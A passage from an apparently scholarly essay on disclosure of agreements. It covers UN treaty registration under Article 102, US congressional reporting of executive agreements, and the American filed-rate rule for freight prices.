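The practice has also affected Switzerland, which joined the United Nations in 2002 and has since tried to file all its new agreements. Many of these refer to older treaties, from before or just after it joined, that neither Switzerland nor its partners had registered, so the Secretariat postponed many of the new filings. Switzerland explained that it had hundreds of old unregistered agreements, and that the strict formalities and the volume of work kept it from catching up completely. Other governments with long backlogs would have the same difficulty, and one that had filed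 nothing for years might decide that it was not worth starting.

Switzerland proposed that the Secretariat register a new treaty even if it refers to unregistered ones, or at least record it in a separate category. If neither was possible, Switzerland wanted the Secretariat to keep holding such treaties, since officials had raised the possibility of refusing them. Switzerland was still pressing its proposal in October 2021, but the regulations the Assembly adopted that December contain neither change.

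The complaint seems justified, but if the Secretariat registered every incomplete filing without comment, governments could file harmless covering letters and withhold the terms that matter. It might be better to register the new treaty at once with a prominent note of what is missing. Readers would then learn more than they do while the treaty waits for registration, and the government would still have a reason to supply the rest.

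### What registration proves in court

In two disputes, the International Court had to decide what registration, or the lack of it, showed about whether the parties had made a treaty. The first was Qatar v. Bahrain (1994), about islands, shoals and a maritime boundary. In December 1987 the two states had sent identical letters to the king of Saudi Arabia, who was mediating, and both accepted that the letters formed a binding agreement. In December 1990 their foreign ministers signed minutes of a further meeting. Qatar said the minutes were also a treaty and allowed it to take the dispute to the Court, while Bahrain said they were only a record of talks.

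Bahrain argued that if Qatar had really believed the minutes were a treaty, it would have registered them sooner. Qatar had waited six months after signing, until shortly before it sued, to register them with the United Nations, and had never registered them with the Arab League. Bahrain had objected to the UN registration.

The Court disagreed, holding that missing or late registration "does not have any consequence for the actual validity of the agreement". It also declined to infer from Qatar's delay what Qatar had believed in 1990. It found that the minutes were a treaty because of their terms and the circumstances in which the ministers had drawn them up. Qatar therefore lost nothing by waiting to register them until it needed the Court. A stricter ruling would have penalized Qatar for late registration of a document that Bahrain had itself signed, without benefiting any third party.

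Somalia v. Kenya (2017) concerned a memorandum from 2009 about the two countries' claims to the seabed. Kenya registered it that year. When Somalia later sued over the maritime boundary, Kenya argued that the memorandum committed them to settle the matter in another way, and Somalia denied that it was a binding treaty at all. The Court looked first at the wording, which suggested a binding agreement. It then noted that Somalia had not protested against the registration for about five years, and counted this in favour of the memorandum's being a treaty. (Kenya still lost the argument, because the Court did not read the memorandum as excluding a lawsuit.)

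Registration carried weight in 2017 but not in 1994, most likely because Somalia did not object to the filing and Bahrain did. When one state files and the other protests, the filing shows only the first state's view. Five years of silence is better evidence that both took the same view. Governments therefore have a reason to watch what their partners file, and a party that worries about a later denial has a reason to file early. Neither reason applies when both parties want the treaty kept secret.

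### How many treaties are missing

Lillich produced a compliance rate with a known denominator, which is rare in this field. While collecting lump-sum settlements for a book, Lillich compared them with the register. In these settlements, one government pays another a single sum to cover the claims of the second government's citizens, for example over nationalised factories. Lillich found 126 concluded between the end of the Second World War and the start of 1971. Only 56 (44%) were in the United Nations Treaty Series.

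Some governments might argue that these settlements are commercial deals outside Article 102. Lillich answered that most states had registered at least one, so they evidently regarded them as treaties. The count required publication as well as registration, and a few recent settlements may only have been awaiting publication. But Lillich could not count settlements that were kept secret from researchers. The figure also covers only one kind of treaty, more than fifty years ago, so it may not hold for treaties in general.

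The omissions could still mislead people. In the Barcelona Traction case of 1970, the International Court rejected Belgium's attempt to claim on behalf of Belgian shareholders in a Canadian company. Almost all of the 70 unpublished settlements allowed claims by shareholders or had been read as allowing them. Lillich wondered whether the Court would have approached the case differently if the judges and lawyers could have easily consulted these settlements. If so, the gap in the register may have harmed Belgium, although nobody had created it to deceive Belgium.

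The United Nations has no figure for the share of treaties that are registered. In the United Nations' *Review of the regulations to give effect to Article 102* (2017), the Secretary-General wrote that a significant number of treaties in force were unregistered and that nobody could establish how many treaties existed. Registrations were averaging more than 1,400 a year, 10% more than in the previous decade, which could reflect better compliance or more treaties. States submitted 3,731 of the 6,205 treaties that entered the records between 1995 and 1999, and the rest came from the United Nations and other international organisations.

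Some regions file far more treaties than others. The table shows each region's share for 2009–2019, as reported by the United Nations, and adds the approximate size of each regional group.

| Regional group | Member states | Share of treaties registered |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29, counting the United States | 61% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 33 | 17% |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 9% |
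| Eastern Europe | 23 | 8% |
| Africa | 54 | 5% |

Per country, the Western group registered more than twenty times as many treaties as the African group. As with the League's counts, a low number may mean that governments conclude fewer treaties or leave the filing to their partners, so the gap does not show how much more often African governments break the rule. If Germany files a treaty it signed with Ghana, the treaty adds to the Western share, although Ghana has also complied. The figures mainly show which governments do the paperwork. An agreement is most likely to go unregistered when both governments lack the staff to file it.

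### Neglect, lack of staff and secrecy

A treaty can be missing from the register because nobody thought to file it, nobody had time, or the parties wanted to hide it. All three cases breach Article 102, but Wilson was concerned only with the last.

Lillich suspected that carelessness and lack of concern explained most of the missing settlements. One can recognise such cases by checking whether the parties published the treaty elsewhere. France and Cuba settled claims in March 1967, and the text appeared in three publications but not in the UN series, so secrecy cannot have been the reason. Two months later Cuba reached a tentative settlement with Spain, which the Spanish embassy told Lillich was classified. Perhaps Franco's government did not want to be seen dealing with Castro's. Lillich found the secrecy "somewhat whimsical", since the French settlement was public.

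Lack of staff is better documented. The United Nations named limited awareness of the duty and a lack of resources as possible reasons for the regional imbalance. Even Switzerland, a rich country with a competent civil service, fell far behind and left hundreds of agreements unregistered.

The filing condition helps explain why. D, the cost of disclosure, has to include the work of preparing the file, with its certified copy, annexes and every language version. For an agreement on student exchanges, disclosure does no harm and the paperwork might take an official a day. But if nobody expects to take that agreement to the International Court, the expected penalty and the loss of enforceability are close to zero, and a day's work is enough to discourage filing. A weak sanction therefore fails to get secret treaties registered and does little to get routine ones registered.

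The Secretariat has been short of resources too. In 2017 it usually registered a treaty within a month of receiving it but took years to publish it in the Treaty Series, mostly because of the translations.

| | April 2017 | May 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Newest volume covered treaties registered in | January 2012 | December 2013 |
| Translation requests outstanding | 862 | 3,665 |
| Pages awaiting publication in translation | 16,651 | 24,979 |

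Member states had once thought a one-year delay in publishing treaties reasonable, but by 2020 the delay was over six years. Registration then slowed too. According to the United Nations, the Treaty Section finished reviewing a backlog of hundreds of submissions from recent years in March 2022. More than 2,000 treaties and related documents were arriving each year.

Governments disagreed about the remedy. Spain suggested that one translation might be enough for a treaty already in Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish. France and Belgium wanted to keep both the English and French translations, partly because the International Court works in those languages. The United States added that the change would hurt poorer countries most, because they could not afford their own translations. In 2021 the Assembly kept both languages but allowed the Secretariat to leave more texts, such as technical annexes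 that change often, out of the printed series.

The delay matters less than it used to because the original text goes online soon after registration. But someone who reads only English may still have to wait years for a translation of a treaty in Thai, unless the parties have supplied one, which they rarely do.

Recent reforms aim to reduce these practical obstacles. In 2021 the Assembly encouraged the Secretary-General to develop an online registration system within existing resources. The Treaty Section also teaches officials how to file. Khng (2023), in *Statement by Mr Nathaniel Khng, Co-Coordinator of the Draft Resolution*, reported that the Section had held no national or regional workshops since 2016, partly for lack of money. It held one in Singapore in November 2024, with more than fifty officials from south-east Asia.

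In October 2025 the Assembly's legal committee debated the role of technology in treaty-making. Aitken (2025), in *Plenary debate on Strengthening and Promoting the International Treaty Framework*, speaking for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, supported the work on the online system and expected it to encourage compliance with Article 102. Khng (2025), in *Statement by Mr Nathaniel Khng, Minister-Counsellor (Legal)*, discussed other uses of technology, including electronic signatures, treaty databases and AI tools for drafting. That November the committee adopted a resolution on the treaty framework without a vote (United Nations, *Sixth Committee (Legal)*, 2026).

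An online form will probably lead governments to register more agreements on student exchanges and air traffic. That would help judges, scholars and officials who need to know what the law is, but it would not make a government file a treaty it wants to hide.

### A defence of secret agreements

Deeks, whose account of government lawyers appeared in the previous section, defends secret agreements that comply with published law, arguing that such agreements have changed since the First World War. The treaties that discredited the practice divided up other people's territory, which modern international law forbids. Today's secret agreements are more likely to deal with intelligence or military cooperation, where publicity could wreck the arrangement or stop the parties from making it.

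Secrecy has sometimes helped to keep the peace. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American government privately assured the Soviet ambassador that its missiles in Turkey would be gone within months, provided Moscow kept the assurance secret. A public offer would have been much harder for President Kennedy to make. Article 102 probably would not have covered this informal assurance, but the same reasoning can apply to a formal treaty.

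One weakness of the defence is that researchers can study only the secret agreements that have leaked or that governments have released. Governments have good reason to release the respectable ones first, so the agreements that remain hidden may be worse.

Lawful agreements can also mislead when kept secret. Britain's secret protocol with Poland in 1939 was not aggressive, but it left readers of the public treaty with a false idea of whom Britain had promised to fight. Washington's assurance about the missiles likewise hid from the Turkish government a bargain over weapons on its own soil. The case for secrecy is strongest when disclosure would help only those who want to sabotage an agreement, and much weaker when another country is making plans based on what it has been told.

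It is also unclear who would check that a secret agreement stays within public law. Usually this falls to the lawyers of the governments that made it, and Donaldson's history shows how readily such lawyers read a duty narrowly when ministers wanted secrecy. Article 102 makes no exception for well-intentioned secrecy, so a government that accepts Deeks's argument must either breach the Charter or avoid making a treaty. An open exemption, with someone outside the two governments approving each use, would be more honest. Lord Robert Cecil's failed 1921 plan, which gave a judge that role, came close to this.

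## United States: reporting executive agreements to Congress

Since 1972 the United States has had a weaker version of the confidential check that Cecil proposed. The Case-Zablocki Act requires the State Department to send Congress every international agreement that the president makes without the Senate's consent, and two congressional committees receive the classified ones in confidence. This duty is separate from registration with the United Nations. Over the years, between about a tenth and two fifths of the agreements that the State Department reported arrived late, and congressional staff have seldom had time to read the agreements they receive. Until 2023 the Act covered only agreements that the parties intended to be legally binding.

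### Executive agreements and the hidden bases

Under the US Constitution, the president can make a treaty only if two thirds of the senators present consent. Presidents now rarely use this procedure. They usually make executive agreements with foreign governments instead, which bind the country under international law as fully as a treaty but never go to the Senate for approval. Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith (2020), in *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements*, estimate that these make up well over 90% of the agreements the country has made since the late 1930s.

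In the most common kind of executive agreement, Congress passes a statute authorising agreements on a subject such as foreign aid, usually with little guidance, and the president can then make one without further approval. Other executive agreements rest on an earlier treaty or on the president's own constitutional powers. Many executive agreements deal with routine matters such as scientific cooperation, but some station troops abroad or promise hundreds of millions of dollars. In most cases the president can bind the country before Congress knows the agreement exists.

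During the Vietnam War, senators began to ask what other commitments the United States had made. In 1969 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee set up a subcommittee under Senator Stuart Symington, which held 37 days of hearings on American forces and bases in 13 countries and in NATO. *Treaties and Other International Agreements*, a study printed for the U.S. Senate in 2001, credits it with uncovering significant security arrangements that Congress had not known about. The subcommittee also warned of "creeping commitment", in which bases, joint planning and joint exercises could assure a foreign government of American support more convincingly than any signed text.

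Senator Clifford Case introduced a bill in December 1970 to make the executive branch report its agreements to Congress. Senator Sam Ervin proposed requiring the executive branch to submit agreements 60 days before they took effect and letting Congress reject them. Congress never enacted Ervin's plan, but the Senate passed Case's bill 81 to 0. The resulting Act gave the State Department 60 days after an agreement took effect to send Congress the text, so Congress would learn of a commitment only once it was binding. The Act set no penalty for failing to send an agreement.

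### From an agency to the public

Hathaway and colleagues interviewed more than a dozen current and former government lawyers to find out how the system worked in practice. Their example is an agreement on scientific cooperation with Kazakhstan. The US Geological Survey wants information about Kazakhstan's minerals, and a specialist office in the State Department suggests an agreement. Under a procedure known as Circular 175, that office requests permission to negotiate and attaches a legal memorandum. The State Department must also give permission to sign, which it can do at the same time as it approves negotiations or later.

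After signing, the agency had 20 days to send the text to State's treaty office. An analyst there wrote a one-page cover memo with the title, the date, a short explanation and the legal authority for the agreement. A courier took the memo and text to the two committees, which were supposed to have them within 60 days of the agreement's taking effect. State then had to put the text on its website within 180 days of that date, unless the agreement fell into one of sixteen exempt categories. (Congress has since shortened these deadlines.)

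The State Department can report another agency's agreement to Congress only if that agency sends it to State. In 1976 the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found 34 agreements with South Korea that had not reached Congress because other agencies had never sent them to State. Congress added the 20-day deadline for sending agreements to State in 1977, and a year later it required agencies to consult State before signing any. GAO (1978) found that reporting had improved substantially, but that there was still no "absolute assurance" that State saw every agreement.

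The committees also received more documents than they wanted. In 1976 the State Department proposed to stop sending most foreign aid agreements worth less than $1 million, if the two committee chairmen agreed, and the threshold later rose. The change was sensible, but it narrowed the Act's coverage within four years of its passage.

### What a lawsuit brought out

For decades, nobody outside the government could check how well the system worked because the State Department did not publish the cover memos. Hathaway and colleagues sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public the right to request government records, and obtained 5,689 memos from January 1989 to January 2017. They then searched the available databases for the corresponding agreements.

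The State Department's public database contained the agreements described in 1,788 memos, or 31% of the total. HeinOnline, a private database that charges for access, had the agreements for 83% of the total. Another 605 memos matched no published text.

The law let State leave out whole categories of agreement, so the 31% is not a compliance rate. But State could have published far more, since a separate government website that ran from 2006 to early 2013 held 88% of the agreements reported for those years.

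HeinOnline's lead was largely due to one law librarian, Igor Kavass. He persuaded the State Department to send him copies of what it sent to Congress, and he searched the National Archives for more. State Department lawyers told Hathaway and colleagues that they trusted HeinOnline's collection more than their own department's. HeinOnline's coverage declined after Kavass died in 2008.

HeinOnline also had the full text of 2,027 agreements for which State produced no memo, so State may never have reported them to Congress. Hathaway and colleagues examined a random sample of 92. About 20% were treaties that the Senate had approved, 9% were non-binding and 2% merely carried out an earlier agreement, so none of these needed a report. Perhaps another 20% were too minor to need one, though the researchers had little confidence in that judgement. Applying these shares to all 2,027 agreements leaves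 about 1,000 that may have gone unreported, or about 1,400 if the minor ones are included.

State may have reported some of these agreements to Congress. It could not at first find the memo for the 2014 security agreement with Afghanistan, which kept nearly 10,000 American troops there, because somebody had misfiled it. Hathaway and colleagues concluded that State had either underreported for decades or wrongly certified to a court that it had handed over all its memos. HeinOnline is incomplete too, so the number of unreported agreements could be lower or higher than these estimates.

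### Reports that nobody had time to read

The agreements that did reach Congress got little attention. Every former congressional staff member who had handled the reports told Hathaway and colleagues that they had no time to review them carefully. None had ever checked whether the law cited in a memo authorised the agreement. The two committees had a handful of lawyers between them to cover all of foreign policy.

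Hathaway and colleagues spent almost two years checking the memos with a team of students. Fewer than half of the memos cited a law that clearly allowed the executive branch to conclude a binding agreement, and nearly a fifth cited nothing that supported one. The agreements may still have been lawful, because until 2014 analysts usually wrote the memos without a lawyer's review and may have overlooked a better authority. But a committee lawyer could have found hundreds of memos in an afternoon that warranted questions to the State Department.

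One staff member said the committees relied on think tanks and advocacy groups to point out problems. That can work well when outsiders can see the documents, but State kept the memos from the public and left most of the agreements off its website, so the outsiders who had time to read them could not get them.

The U.S. Senate study judged the Act more favorably, crediting it with improving relations between Congress and the executive branch and helping the State Department gain control over other agencies' agreements. Committee staff were satisfied that State passed on every agreement it knew about. Three years later, in 2004, a House committee learned that more than 600 agreements dating back to 1997 had never reached Congress because of management failures inside the State Department.

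### Late reports and withheld money

In 1978 the State Department sent Congress 132 of 520 agreements late, about a quarter. That year Congress told the president to explain late reports annually. The late share then fluctuated, and was 13.5% (220 of 1,634) for 1993–1999. By the U.S. Senate study's yearly counts, 117 of the 1,245 late agreements between 1978 and 1999 were classified, so some reports sent through the confidential channel to the two committees were late too.

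The 2004 discovery makes the improvement of the 1990s look doubtful, because the count of late agreements left out those that were never reported. State reported 577 agreements for 1997–1999, of which 78 (13.5%) were late. If 200 of the 600 missing agreements dated from those three years, a number chosen purely for illustration, the share that was late or missing would be 36%.

Congress twice tried to penalize late reporting. In 1987 it barred agencies from spending money to carry out an agreement that had been reported late until Congress received the text. The rule applied to fiscal years 1988 and 1989 (October 1987 to September 1989). The yearly figures in the U.S. Senate study allow a rough test of its effect.

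| Year | Agreements reported | Late | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 383 | 65 | 17.0% |
| 1987 | 396 | 57 | 14.4% |
| 1988 (money withheld) | 412 | 79 | 19.2% |
| 1989 (money withheld) | 344 | 55 | 16.0% |
| 1990 | 364 | 51 | 14.0% |
| 1991 | 280 | 30 | 10.7% |

The share of agreements reported late did not fall while the rule was in force. It averaged 15.7% in the two years before, 17.7% in the two years with the rule and 12.6% in the two years after. The rise in 1988 is small enough to be chance. It could even mean that the rule worked, because any old, forgotten agreements that an agency sent in under the threat would have counted as late. But these figures are not evidence that withholding money made officials more punctual.

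Congress revived the rule for 2005–2007 after the discovery of the 600 missing agreements. The effect of this second attempt is harder to judge. Hathaway and colleagues found that about 40% of agreements were late in 2006–2013, but that period includes less than two years under the rule and more than five years after it. The figure does rule out any lasting improvement. According to Lawfare, an online publication on national security law, both episodes were unpleasant for State Department lawyers but did not do enough to secure real oversight.

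The sanction shared weaknesses with the League's rule. It ended as soon as the text arrived, and it had no effect on an agreement that needed no funding. It could also penalise the wrong agency. If State's treaty office mislaid a text that another agency had sent on time, that agency's programme would have lost its funding. State itself was responsible for 290 of the 643 late reports in 2006–2013, and the Defense Department for 142.

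Hathaway and colleagues preferred the system for domestic regulations, which agencies must publish in an official gazette, the Federal Register. An agency generally cannot enforce an unpublished regulation against someone who did not know of it, so it has a strong reason to publish. They recommended that the State Department likewise publish every unclassified executive agreement, but admitted that publicity might discourage some useful but unpopular ones.

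The reason to publish regulations applies less readily to executive agreements. A business accused of breaking a regulation will check whether the agency published it, but the other party to an executive agreement is a foreign government, which already has the text and has no reason to look for it in a gazette.

### Oral and non-binding promises

If only written agreements must be reported, two governments can avoid reporting by agreeing orally. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee worried about this in 1978, particularly because many agreements between intelligence services were oral. Congress therefore required officials to put any oral international agreement in writing and report it as they would a written one.

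State officials said that US agencies do not make oral international agreements, according to *International Commitments* (2026), an audit by the same office, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO). State reported none to Congress between October 2023 and March 2025. Perhaps the rule ended the practice. But the officials' statement is hard to test, because an unrecorded conversation leaves nothing for an auditor to find.

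A larger gap concerned agreements that the parties did not intend to be legally binding. The State Department's 1981 rules excluded documents with only "political or moral weight", which the U.S. Senate study called "gray area" agreements. Its best-known example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a set of political undertakings on security and cooperation in Europe. Officials who wanted to keep Congress from learning of a promise could state in the text that it created no legal obligations, much as British officials in 1927 called their understanding with Italy a gentlemen's agreement.

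Hathaway and colleagues doubted that this happened on a large scale before 2017, since only 9% of their sample was non-binding. Governments also have innocent reasons to choose non-binding instruments, which are quicker to agree and easier to change. By 2022, though, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee complained that these instruments had multiplied and that Congress saw less and less of what the country was promising. Non-binding instruments can deal with matters as important as those in any treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), a memorandum the United States signed with Iran in June 2026 was non-binding.

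Congress amended the Act in December 2022, and the new rules took effect in September 2023. The State Department must now report a non-binding instrument to Congress if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee asks for it in writing. Agencies must send binding and non-binding texts to the State Department within 15 days. The department must pass them to Congress the month after signature and report again once they take effect. It must publish most of them within 120 days after they take effect and state the legal authority for each.

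This was a direct response to displacement. For these instruments, the duty now depends on how much a promise matters, whatever its legal form. Three gaps remain:

- The Act exempts non-binding instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. The Congressional Research Service notes that some scholars believe this excludes a considerable number.
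- The rule about putting oral agreements in writing does not clearly apply to non-binding ones.
- Each agency judges for itself whether an instrument is significant enough to report, and it does not need State's permission to sign one.

If a general told a foreign minister that American troops would stay at a base for ten years, with nothing in writing and no legal obligation, probably nobody would have to inform Congress. The Symington subcommittee had been looking for promises of this kind.

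### The 2026 audit

The amendment also required GAO to review how State was applying the new rules. GAO checked whether State had met the deadlines for the 311 unclassified agreements and instruments it reported between October 2023 and March 2025. State had reported 90 of them late at one or both of the required points, by an average of more than two monthly reports. For example, State should have reported an agreement of 4 November 2024 by the end of December, but Congress did not receive it until the end of March.

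GAO then drew a sample to estimate how much State had published.

| | Binding agreements | Non-binding instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Reported late to Congress | 30% | 25% |
| Published by July 2025 | 77% | 100% |
| Published within 120 days | 38% | 78% |

Across both kinds, State published about 53% on time and 33% late, and had not published the remaining 14% by July 2025. The record was better for non-binding instruments, the newer duty. That may be because the treaty office checks that everyone involved agrees to an instrument's release when it collects it. An agency can also decide that an embarrassing instrument is not significant and never send it in, which would improve the figures for the rest.

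Officials attributed the delays to signed copies that came by post, missing translations, staff turnover and clerical errors. State's computer system did not record which agency had made an agreement or when the agency sent it in, so staff had to go through their records by hand to learn that the 90 late items came from 19 agencies.

These figures cover only agreements that State received. GAO did not search for others, and State has no good way of finding them. Each month State asks more than 100 agencies for non-binding instruments and tells them to reply only if they have one. An agency that doesn't reply may have nothing to report or may have forgotten to answer. GAO recommended that agencies periodically confirm, perhaps once a year, that they had submitted everything, but State called this unreasonable.

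GAO's argument is stronger. A yearly confirmation would take little work, and an official who has to sign one is more likely to look through the files first. State had also failed to set up the channel the amendment required for its own staff to report violations, though it has now agreed to do so.

Published texts were hard to use as well. The State Department spread them and their legal authorities over four web pages that could not be searched together. A reader who wanted a non-binding instrument and its legal authority, but did not know the month of publication, might have had to open 54 files. For binding agreements, the text and the legal authority had different numbers, so readers could not be sure which authority went with which text.

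### The deportation deals of 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that El Salvador's president had agreed to take deported criminals of any nationality and jail them, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights v. Department of State*. In March the two governments exchanged diplomatic notes under which El Salvador would receive money and other support for taking people from the United States. The State Department classified the notes as a non-binding instrument.

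In April the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee used the new power to demand the text, and State included the notes in its May report to Congress. It is unclear whether State would have reported them without the request. Before the amendment, it could have refused on the ground that the notes were not binding. But the senator could ask only because Rubio had already announced the deal, and members of Congress cannot request an arrangement they have never heard of.

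State has since reported several more arrangements for sending people to countries other than their own. The administration holds that Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the president's powers, allows the president to represent the country abroad and choose the form of its diplomacy, and that the president therefore needs no statute or Senate vote to make a non-binding arrangement. In a case about foreign companies, at least one appeals court has accepted that Article II allows non-binding commitments if they are consistent with the president's powers at home.

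Critics object both to the deals and to how little State discloses about them. The Act requires a detailed description of the legal authority for each instrument, but State has given the same general statement about Article II for every non-binding one. GAO found that State had never asked agencies for anything more specific. Readers cannot tell from the general statement which law allowed the government to pay El Salvador. State has agreed to ask agencies for this information.

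Five non-profits that provide legal help to immigrants and criminal defendants sued over the El Salvador deal in June 2025. Judge James Boasberg dismissed the case in March 2026 because the non-profits had not shown that winning would remedy the harm they claimed, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump Prevails in Legal Fight Over US-El Salvador Migrant Pact* (2026) reports. He therefore did not decide whether the deal was lawful.

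Timing matters more for deportation arrangements than for most agreements, because the government may deport people before their lawyers can read the text. Even if the State Department meets every deadline, an arrangement that takes effect on 1 March need not appear on its website until 29 June.

A broader lawsuit may do more to enforce the Act. In March 2026 the publisher of Lawfare sued State for publishing agreements late or not at all, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Department Sued Over International Agreement Disclosures* (2026). CREW (2026), a watchdog group that supports the suit, argued that without a court order Americans would have only an "opaque understanding" of agreements made in their name. State asked the court to dismiss the case, but on 31 August the court rejected most of State's arguments. It held that a reader who cannot get a text the Act requires State to publish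 has enough of an injury to sue.

The court has not yet decided whether State broke the law, and other courts have sometimes required proof of further harm. If the ruling stands, outsiders who want to read the agreements will be able to sue for them, a means of enforcement the Act lacked for fifty years. Such suits would still not reach exempt instruments, or those that nobody outside the government suspects exist.

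In February 2026 the State Department announced eleven new frameworks or memoranda with other countries on critical minerals and mentioned ten earlier ones, but it withheld the texts. The announcement alone does not prove a violation, because the 120-day deadline may not have passed for the new ones and some may be exempt. The campaign group Public Citizen had to take the slower route of requesting the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, and it sued when the department did not process the request in time.

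## Freight rates and air fares: public prices and secret discounts

American freight law was much harsher on unfiled promises than any of the treaty rules. From 1887 railroads had to publish their rates and charge exactly those rates, and from 1903 it was a crime for a railroad to give a secret discount or for a customer to take one. Courts also made customers pay the filed price when the carrier had promised them a lower one. Even so, unfiled discounts became common in trucking in the 1980s, and when many truckers went bankrupt, the people winding them up sued tens of thousands of customers for the difference. Evidence from concrete and air travel suggests that public prices can also help competing sellers keep prices high.

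### Rebates to large shippers

In the nineteenth century, American railroads often posted one rate for everyone and quietly refunded part of it to favoured customers, the best known of which was Standard Oil. The dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Maislin Industries, U.S., Inc., et al. v. Primary Steel, Inc., et al* (1990) quotes Judge Richard Posner's explanation of the practice. Railroads had heavy fixed costs and recovered them mainly from customers with poor alternatives. A large refinery could make two railroads compete for its business, while a small one beside a single line could not. The small refiner therefore paid more for transport than its biggest competitor and could not find out how much more.

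The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 banned unjust discrimination between shippers. It also required railroads to publish their rates, file them with a new agency, the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), and collect exactly the published rate. Rebates continued because neither the railroad nor the shipper had any reason to report them. In 1892 the Supreme Court allowed a Chicago grain merchant to refuse to tell a grand jury whether he had paid less than the published rate, since his answer might incriminate him. Some courts also required proof that another shipper had paid more for the same service before they would find a violation.

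The Elkins Act of 1903 removed the need for that proof by making any departure from the filed rate an offence. It covered anyone who gave, asked for or accepted a discount, and it made companies liable along with their employees. Each offence carried a fine of $1,000 to $20,000. The Act dropped the prison terms in the earlier law, but Congress restored them in 1906 and added a penalty of three times the rebate for a shipper who knowingly took one.

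In the most famous prosecution, in 1907, a judge fined Standard Oil of Indiana $29.24 million, the maximum for each of 1,462 carloads of oil that had travelled at 6 cents per hundred pounds when the filed rate was 18 cents. The company never paid the fine, which an appeals court overturned a year later, partly because the judge had held that a shipper could be guilty without knowing the filed rate.

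### The filed price binds

In civil disputes, not knowing the filed rate was no excuse. Under the filed-rate rule, the carrier must collect the filed price and the shipper must pay it, even if they agreed on a different one.

Suppose a carrier has filed a rate of 100 per load, but its salesman promises a shipper 80. The shipper sends 1,000 loads and pays 80,000. The carrier can still demand another 20,000, and under the law of the 1980s it had three years to sue. The shipper cannot defend itself by arguing that it had a contract, that the salesman misled it, or that it set its own prices assuming transport would cost 80. If it knew the discount was unlawful, it also owes the government 60 per load. Being caught then costs it 80 per load, while the discount saves it 20, so taking the discount saves money on average only if the chance of being caught is below one in four.

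The U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule in 1915 to a railway passenger whose ticket agent had quoted too low a fare. This seems hard on the passenger, but an exception for honest mistakes would have been easy to abuse. The ICC had warned in 1907 that billing clerks "might easily become experts in the making of errors" for favoured customers. The only way to avoid the filed rate under the rule was to persuade the ICC that it was unreasonable.

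The rule could override even a contract that was lawful when made. Armour, a meat packer, had a contract to ship at the filed rate. The railroad then filed a higher rate, but Armour kept paying the old one. In 1908 the Supreme Court upheld Armour's conviction under the Elkins Act, reasoning that the law would fail if private agreements could change a rate meant to be public.

In the filing condition (D < pF + E), the rule makes E, the loss of enforceability, equal to the whole discount. But the shipper loses the discount only if the carrier demands the money. A carrier that hopes for more business is unlikely to sue a customer for paying the price it offered, so in practice E was close to zero as long as the carrier stayed solvent.

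### Bankrupt truckers and their customers

Congress put trucking companies under the same rules in 1935. In 1980 it lifted many restrictions on who could enter the business and what they could charge, and truckers began to bargain with individual shippers. An appeals court opinion published by FindLaw notes that they often neglected to file the prices they agreed. Filing was not difficult, since from 1984 a lower rate could take effect the day after the carrier filed it. Carriers could also avoid filing by signing a kind of exclusive contract that the ICC had exempted. Many discounts therefore probably went unfiled through carelessness, and the shippers assumed that the carriers had filed them.

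The competition that produced the discounts also drove many truckers into bankruptcy. A bankruptcy trustee collects what a failed company is owed and pays its creditors, and doesn't need to keep the company's customers. Trustees hired auditors to compare old invoices with the filed rates, then billed shippers for the difference. Trustees had both the evidence of a secret deal and a reason to challenge it, which nobody had under the League of Nations' rule on secret treaties.

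The ICC thought this unfair. Under a policy it adopted in 1986, it could find that a carrier acted unreasonably by agreeing on a low rate, failing to file it, and later demanding the higher filed rate. A dispute over Quinn Freight Lines' shipments for Primary Steel tested the policy. Quinn carried 1,081 shipments for Primary between 1981 and 1983 at rates it never filed. After Quinn's parent company, Maislin, went bankrupt, its estate billed Primary for $187,923.36, or about $174 a shipment. The ICC found that Primary had reasonably relied on Quinn to file the rates and owed nothing more, and two lower courts agreed.

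In June 1990 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the lower courts by seven votes to two. It held that the ICC had no power to excuse what the statute forbade. If carriers could rely on unfiled prices, the ICC could not review them, and other shippers could not tell whether they had grounds to complain of discrimination. The majority also had little sympathy for Primary, since a shipper strong enough to bargain for a discount could have asked for proof that the carrier had filed it, and commercial services already supplied up-to-date filed rates.

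That suggestion is similar to how a browser requires a log's receipt before it accepts a website's certificate. The suggestion would have worked for a large company with a freight department, but a small business that sent a few loads a year was less likely to know it needed to ask. Justice Stevens, dissenting, pointed out that nothing in the record showed harm to any other shipper or to a competing trucker. His view seems right for the trucking industry of the 1980s, where a shipper who disliked one carrier's price could easily find another carrier. The majority's concern about discrimination applied much better to the old railroads.

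GAO's *Trucking Transportation* (1993) gives the best idea of the scale. Forty-eight estates reported seeking $1.22 billion from shippers, including $1.07 billion sought by ten large estates. Forty estates had sued 45,733 shippers, though this counts a shipper twice if two estates sued it. Some claims were not about unfiled discounts. The breakdown below covers only the estates that provided one, which represent about 27% of the total value.

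| Basis of the claim | Share of value |
|---|---|
| The agreed rate was never filed | 39% |
| The contract allegedly broke the law or ICC rules | 37% |
| The parties disagreed about which filed rate applied | 23% |

Suing was also an inefficient way to help creditors. Estates collected an average of 39% of the original value of the claims they had finished pursuing, and kept 19% after paying lawyers and auditors. At those rates, the 20,000 claim in the example would cost the shipper about 7,700 and bring the estate about 3,800.

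GAO wrote that nobody knew the national total of undercharge claims. The then transportation secretary put it between $200 million and $27 billion, according to the Recycled Materials Association's *Undercharge Claims*. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking later reported that $27 billion had been billed, but that looks doubtful given GAO's survey.

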